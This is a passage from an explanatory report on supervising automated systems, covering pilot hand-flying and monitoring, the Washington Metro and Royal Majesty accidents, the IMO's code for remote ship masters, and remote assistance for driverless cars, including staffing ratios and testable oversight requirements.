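Nothing on the aircraft had broken. The NTSB blamed the crew's flying and monitoring. It also blamed automation so complex that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained it adequately, and criticised Asiana for encouraging pilots to use as much automation as possible. More hand-flying might have made the pilot quicker to check his speed, though no investigation could establish that. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, cites the Asiana flight, along with Air France 447 and Colgan Air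 3407, as an example of every category of monitoring deficiency. The committee partly blames airlines' policies and training for such failures.

### Current guidance on hand-flying and monitoring

The FAA now wants airlines to encourage hand-flying on passenger flights. In suitable conditions, pilots should at least sometimes fly a whole departure or arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides when to hand-fly after weighing the weather, traffic, fatigue and the aircraft's condition. One suggested training exercise is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors or autothrottle. This is close to what the Asiana crew needed to do.

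The FAA advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This advice is reasonable given the studies of pilots' skills, since ten hours of steering would do little for navigation or diagnosis. Without a quota, however, an inspector cannot easily tell whether an airline's pilots practise enough. Judging this is even harder for long-haul flights, where several pilots share one aircraft and some get few chances to fly it.

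Under the guidance on monitoring, the monitoring pilot should speak up when the aircraft leaves its intended path. An airline's procedure may require the monitoring pilot to take control if, for example, the pilot flying does not respond to two such calls. Pilots should also use rules of thumb to check whether a computer's answer is plausible. In one sample that the FAA quotes, pilots missed 44 per cent of their own errors in entering data or using the systems.

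Airlines can also make monitoring easier by removing distractions. One airline required a passenger announcement as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when controllers tended to issue new altitudes and radio frequencies. It dropped the rule after noticing that the announcement distracted one of the pilots then.

In a 2013 safety bulletin, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly recommended hand-flying both in training and on suitable passenger flights. European rules also allow "evidence-based training", in which instructors grade manual control and the use of automation as separate competencies, so an airline can see when a pilot is good at one but weak at the other.

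Neither the FAA circular nor the EASA bulletin is binding, although both regulators have binding rules on pilot training. Their advice is based mostly on accident investigations, operational data and expert judgement. No experiment has shown how much a given amount of hand-flying reduces accidents, and accidents are so rare that such an experiment would be almost impossible.

Aviation's other safeguard is the second pilot. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could yet show that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as having two.

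### Trains

Rail automation has an advantage over aviation, because a train that stops on its track is usually safe. Designers can therefore make equipment stop the train when it loses a signal. Railways use grades to describe how work is divided between staff and automation. At grade 2, common on metros, the train drives itself between stations while a driver handles the doors, starts the train and deals with faults. At grade 4 there are no staff on board, and people in a control room supervise many trains.

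Many train cabs contain a vigilance device, which applies the brakes if the driver does not press a pedal or button when prompted. This can show that the driver is awake, but drivers can learn to press the pedal without looking at the track, much as motorists learn to nudge a steering wheel.

A collision on the Washington Metro on 22 June 2009 shows the limits of having a driver as a backup. A track circuit, which detects whether a section of track is occupied, failed to detect a stationary train near Fort Totten station, so the automatic system set the train behind it to run at full speed. The driver of the moving train applied the emergency brake when she saw the stopped train, but it was too late to prevent the collision, which killed her and eight passengers.

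The train operator seems to have done what her job required. The equipment gave her no warning, and the stopped train came into view too late for her to stop. Metro then ran its trains manually for 15 years and began restoring automatic driving in December 2024. Human intervention is far more useful when railway staff have more time, as British signallers do when they override automatic route setting.

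### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had plenty of time to notice that their GPS had lost its signal. In June 1995, about an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people on board, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It chirped briefly and showed "DR" on a small display.

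The autopilot did not detect this change and kept steering by the estimated position as if it were a satellite fix. Over the next 34 hours, wind and current carried the ship 17 nautical miles off course, an average of half a nautical mile an hour, which was too little to look wrong in any one hour.

The officers checked the position regularly, but they took it from the same GPS receiver. They did not compare it with the position from a separate radio navigation system on the bridge, which would have revealed the error. As they approached the coast, an officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one and took it for the right buoy. The officer on the next watch did not see the following buoy but told the captain that he had. That night the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, but no one was injured.

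The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, together with poor training, design and procedures. The charge of overreliance is easier to support here than in many accidents, because the officers had 34 hours to make a one-minute comparison with the second navigation system. As in the life-support experiments, a record of the officers' checks would have looked reassuring, but those checks could not detect the fault because they used the same faulty data.

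### What the new ship code asks of a remote master

A ship's master may soon supervise the ship from an office ashore. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The non-mandatory code took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026).

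The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) includes text requiring every ship, however autonomous, to have a human master who is responsible for it at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment.

The code asks for the following, among other things:

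- The master approves the voyage plan before the navigation system uses it.
- The master can intervene when necessary, using an override that is simple, works immediately and is independent of the system it controls.
- Anyone taking over gets enough time and information to understand the situation first.
- Remote operators meet at least the same standard of qualification as seagoing officers, with extra training in remote work.
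- The ship enters a planned "fallback state" if it can no longer operate within its limits, for example after losing contact with the shore.
- Critical systems raise an alert when they exceed, or are about to exceed, the conditions they were designed for.

The last item addresses much of what went wrong on the Royal Majesty, provided that the alert is more noticeable than a few chirps.

These provisions leave much to national authorities. The code calls for "ample time" to take over but gives no figure, and its chapter on manning sets no maximum number of ships per person. Each ship needs its own document stating the minimum crew, including remote operators, and a centre that runs several ships needs a plan covering them all. If a centre has approval for one ship and adds a second, the authority may have to review the assumptions behind that approval. This is a sensible way to prevent a company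 from quietly adding ships without adding staff.

The code says that crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task", which seems unrealistic. Nothing in the research on takeovers suggests that people can do this after watching a system work for hours. The code also allows authorities to count remote work as sea service when officers renew their certificates, so an officer could stay qualified for years without handling a ship from its bridge.

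The shipping news site gCaptain lists the master's legal role, remote operators' responsibilities and liability for automated decisions among the main unresolved issues in the IMO's review. The code now makes the master responsible, but a court may still have to decide whether a person ashore is to blame for a decision that software made in a second.

### Remote driving and remote advice

For cars, "remote operator" can mean either a remote driver, who steers, brakes and accelerates from elsewhere, or a remote adviser, who answers a question or suggests a path. The car's automated driving system determines whether and how to act on the adviser's input.

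Delay matters much more for a remote driver than for a remote adviser. If video of the road and the driver's commands take a total of 0.3 seconds to travel between her and the car, a car going 50 kilometres per hour moves about 4 metres in that time, before counting her own reaction time. At 16 kilometres per hour, it moves 1.3 metres. Delay matters less for an adviser if the car is stationary or checks the road again before following her suggestion.

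The best public evidence on these jobs comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey. Seven companies, including the driverless lorry operator Aurora (2026), answered his questions in letters. His office asked follow-up questions and published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst delay disclosed | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
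| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from the Philippines | None | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 3 km/h |
| Tesla | None given | None | Yes, up to 16 km/h, as a last resort |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | None | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None | No |
| Zoox | None given | 333 ms | No |
| Aurora | None given | None | No |

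Waymo had never used its creeping function outside training. Tesla's limits also provide protection, because the car must be stationary before a person can start driving it, and errors are less dangerous at low speed.

These delays don't include the time a person takes to think. Waymo wrote in its letter that the time from the car's request to the answer is "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving itself during that time and resolves most of its questions before anyone answers. But an average gives little information about the worst cases, and no company disclosed how often its cars ask for help. Waymo said that this information would help competitors. Without it, nobody outside the companies can work out how much the cars depend on their advisers.

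### Advice that the car may decline

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. This safeguard works when the car can detect the danger. For example, if an adviser suggests a path and a cyclist then rides into it, the car can wait.

A car's sensors are a weaker safeguard against incorrect remote advice when the car requests help because its software cannot interpret a scene. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes an NTSB investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote adviser. The car's path could have been clear, leaving no obstacle for its sensors to detect that would contradict the adviser. A car can use its sensors to check whether a gap is clear, but it has little basis for rejecting a person's answer about what a sign or signal means.

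Markey's office asks whether the adviser lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated image, but neither has been established. Someone with a licence and a perfect connection could make the same mistake by looking at the picture too quickly.

The vehicle also needs to stay safe if no answer comes. Aurora requires this of its lorries, which can pull off the motorway, for example. Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox describe similar arrangements. Markey's office objects that a car may be unable to reach a safe place without advice. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 illustrated the problem. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The company said afterwards that the outage had caused a surge of requests and delayed the answers. Cars waited in the street and added to the congestion.

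### Why the size of the fleet matters

A person who supervises one reliable car has almost nothing to do, so the problems of wandering attention and lost practice return. If the car travels at 30 miles an hour and needs help once every 1,000 miles, she will wait an average of 33 hours for a request. Sharing a large fleet among a pool of staff shortens the wait, as would giving one pilot 50 drones.

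Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. The cars drove over four million miles a week, which works out to roughly 340 miles per staff-hour on duty. Waymo does not disclose how often its cars make requests, so the rates below are illustrative.

| Average distance between one car's requests | Time between requests for each adviser |
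|---|---|
| 10 miles | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 miles | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 miles | 3 hours |
| 10,000 miles | 29 hours |

As the software improves, requests become rarer, and a company has a financial reason to keep its advisers busy by giving each of them more cars. The only public account of the workload is old and second-hand. In 2021, an anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly said he had to intervene about 30 times a day, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

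Frequent requests for help keep remote operators alert, but give them practice only with common problems. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of requests for remote help in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, so they make up much less of a new adviser's practice. Collisions are rarer still, and Waymo sends those to a separate team of its most experienced staff. Each member of that team gets more practice, which is probably better than having everyone handle a collision once in several years.

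Large fleets are also vulnerable to events that affect many cars at once. Suppose 500 cars ask for help in the same minute, each answer takes 20 seconds, and 70 people are on duty. The last cars will get their answers after about 160 seconds, even though the same staff could easily handle ordinary days. A ratio of cars to people does not capture this risk. Zoox more usefully monitors how busy its advisers are and, if necessary, brings in more staff or takes cars out of service.

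### Who regulates remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, and Markey's office found that companies had set their own limits on communication delay. An industry group published voluntary guidance in 2023, and in 2025 Waymo had an outside auditor check its operation against that guidance. California has its own training requirements for remote staff. When Markey announced his findings, he promised a bill to regulate remote staff's location, qualifications, communication delays and reporting.

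Working conditions differ accordingly. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility's specialists work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Half of Waymo's advisers work in the Philippines and hold local licences. The letters describe tests, audits and coaching in some detail, but none reports how often advisers give a wrong answer. That figure would show whether these differences matter.

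Germany regulates the supervision of driverless vehicles and remote driving separately. A 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, who can approve a manoeuvre or shut the vehicle down but does not have to watch it constantly. Rules in force since December 2025 allow trials of remote driving.

### Requirements an assessor could check

The accidents and experiments suggest five requirements that an assessor could test before approving a supervised system.

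| Requirement | What the assessor would examine | What is well supported | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates by type | Misses, false alarms and wrong actions, and how many come without a warning | Different errors change people's behaviour in different ways | The acceptable rate of each |
| Detection and takeover | How real operators handle unannounced failures after long uneventful periods | People often respond late to failures they do not expect | The pass mark |
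| Vehicles per person | Waiting times and wrong answers on a normal day and in a mass outage | Waiting times grow when many vehicles need help at once | Any fixed ratio |
| Practice | Performance after the longest break the company allows, including diagnosis | Unused skills fade, and some fade faster than others | The number of hours |
| A safe stop without a human | What the vehicle does when the assessor cuts the connection or nobody answers | A safe stop does not depend on attention or skill | Which places are safe enough to stop in |

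The assessor should look at the slowest responses as well as the average, and needs to run enough trials. If operators catch all of 20 staged failures, they could still be missing as many as 14 per cent of failures, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They would have to catch 59 in a row to show that they miss no more than 5 per cent, and 299 in a row for 1 per cent.

Such tests have to resemble real work. An operator who expects a failure at the end of every shift will be ready for it, so the assessor should spread failures unpredictably across many ordinary shifts. A company could do this in a simulator, or by mixing recorded requests with real ones when a mistake could not affect a vehicle on the road. Airlines already test pilots regularly, but many of the exercises are familiar. The FAA recommends adding unexpected ones.

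As with pilots' currency rules, hours alone reveal little about skill, so practice should also have to meet a standard of performance.

### When a system should not depend on rescue

Suppose a vehicle has a dangerous failure once every 100,000 hours, and the public will accept one resulting crash every 10 million hours. The supervisor would have to prevent a crash in 99 of every 100 failures. If she prevented only 90, crashes would be ten times too frequent. The company would then have to make the failure ten times rarer or add a second automatic system to handle it.

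There is a good case for not relying at all on a person to step in when automation fails if they have less time than people have needed in realistic tests, or no sign that anything is wrong. The Washington train driver had too little time, and the Royal Majesty's officers had a sign so faint that they missed it for 34 hours. Naming a human as the safeguard in such cases gives the company someone to blame but does little to make the system safer.

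The main argument for keeping people in charge is that designers cannot foresee everything. In 2009, a US Airways plane lost power in both engines after hitting a flock of geese. The crew landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The pilots had an unmistakable warning, a few minutes to act and long experience of flying by hand. They also had no alternative, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air and wait for help.

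A driverless car can usually stop safely, so its designers have less excuse for relying on a remote operator to prevent a crash, although the operator is still useful for getting a stopped car moving again. Aircraft and ships need capable people for longer, because an aircraft can't stop in flight and stopping a ship can be dangerous. Even there, designers can automate the response to foreseeable failures that leave too little time for a person to act.
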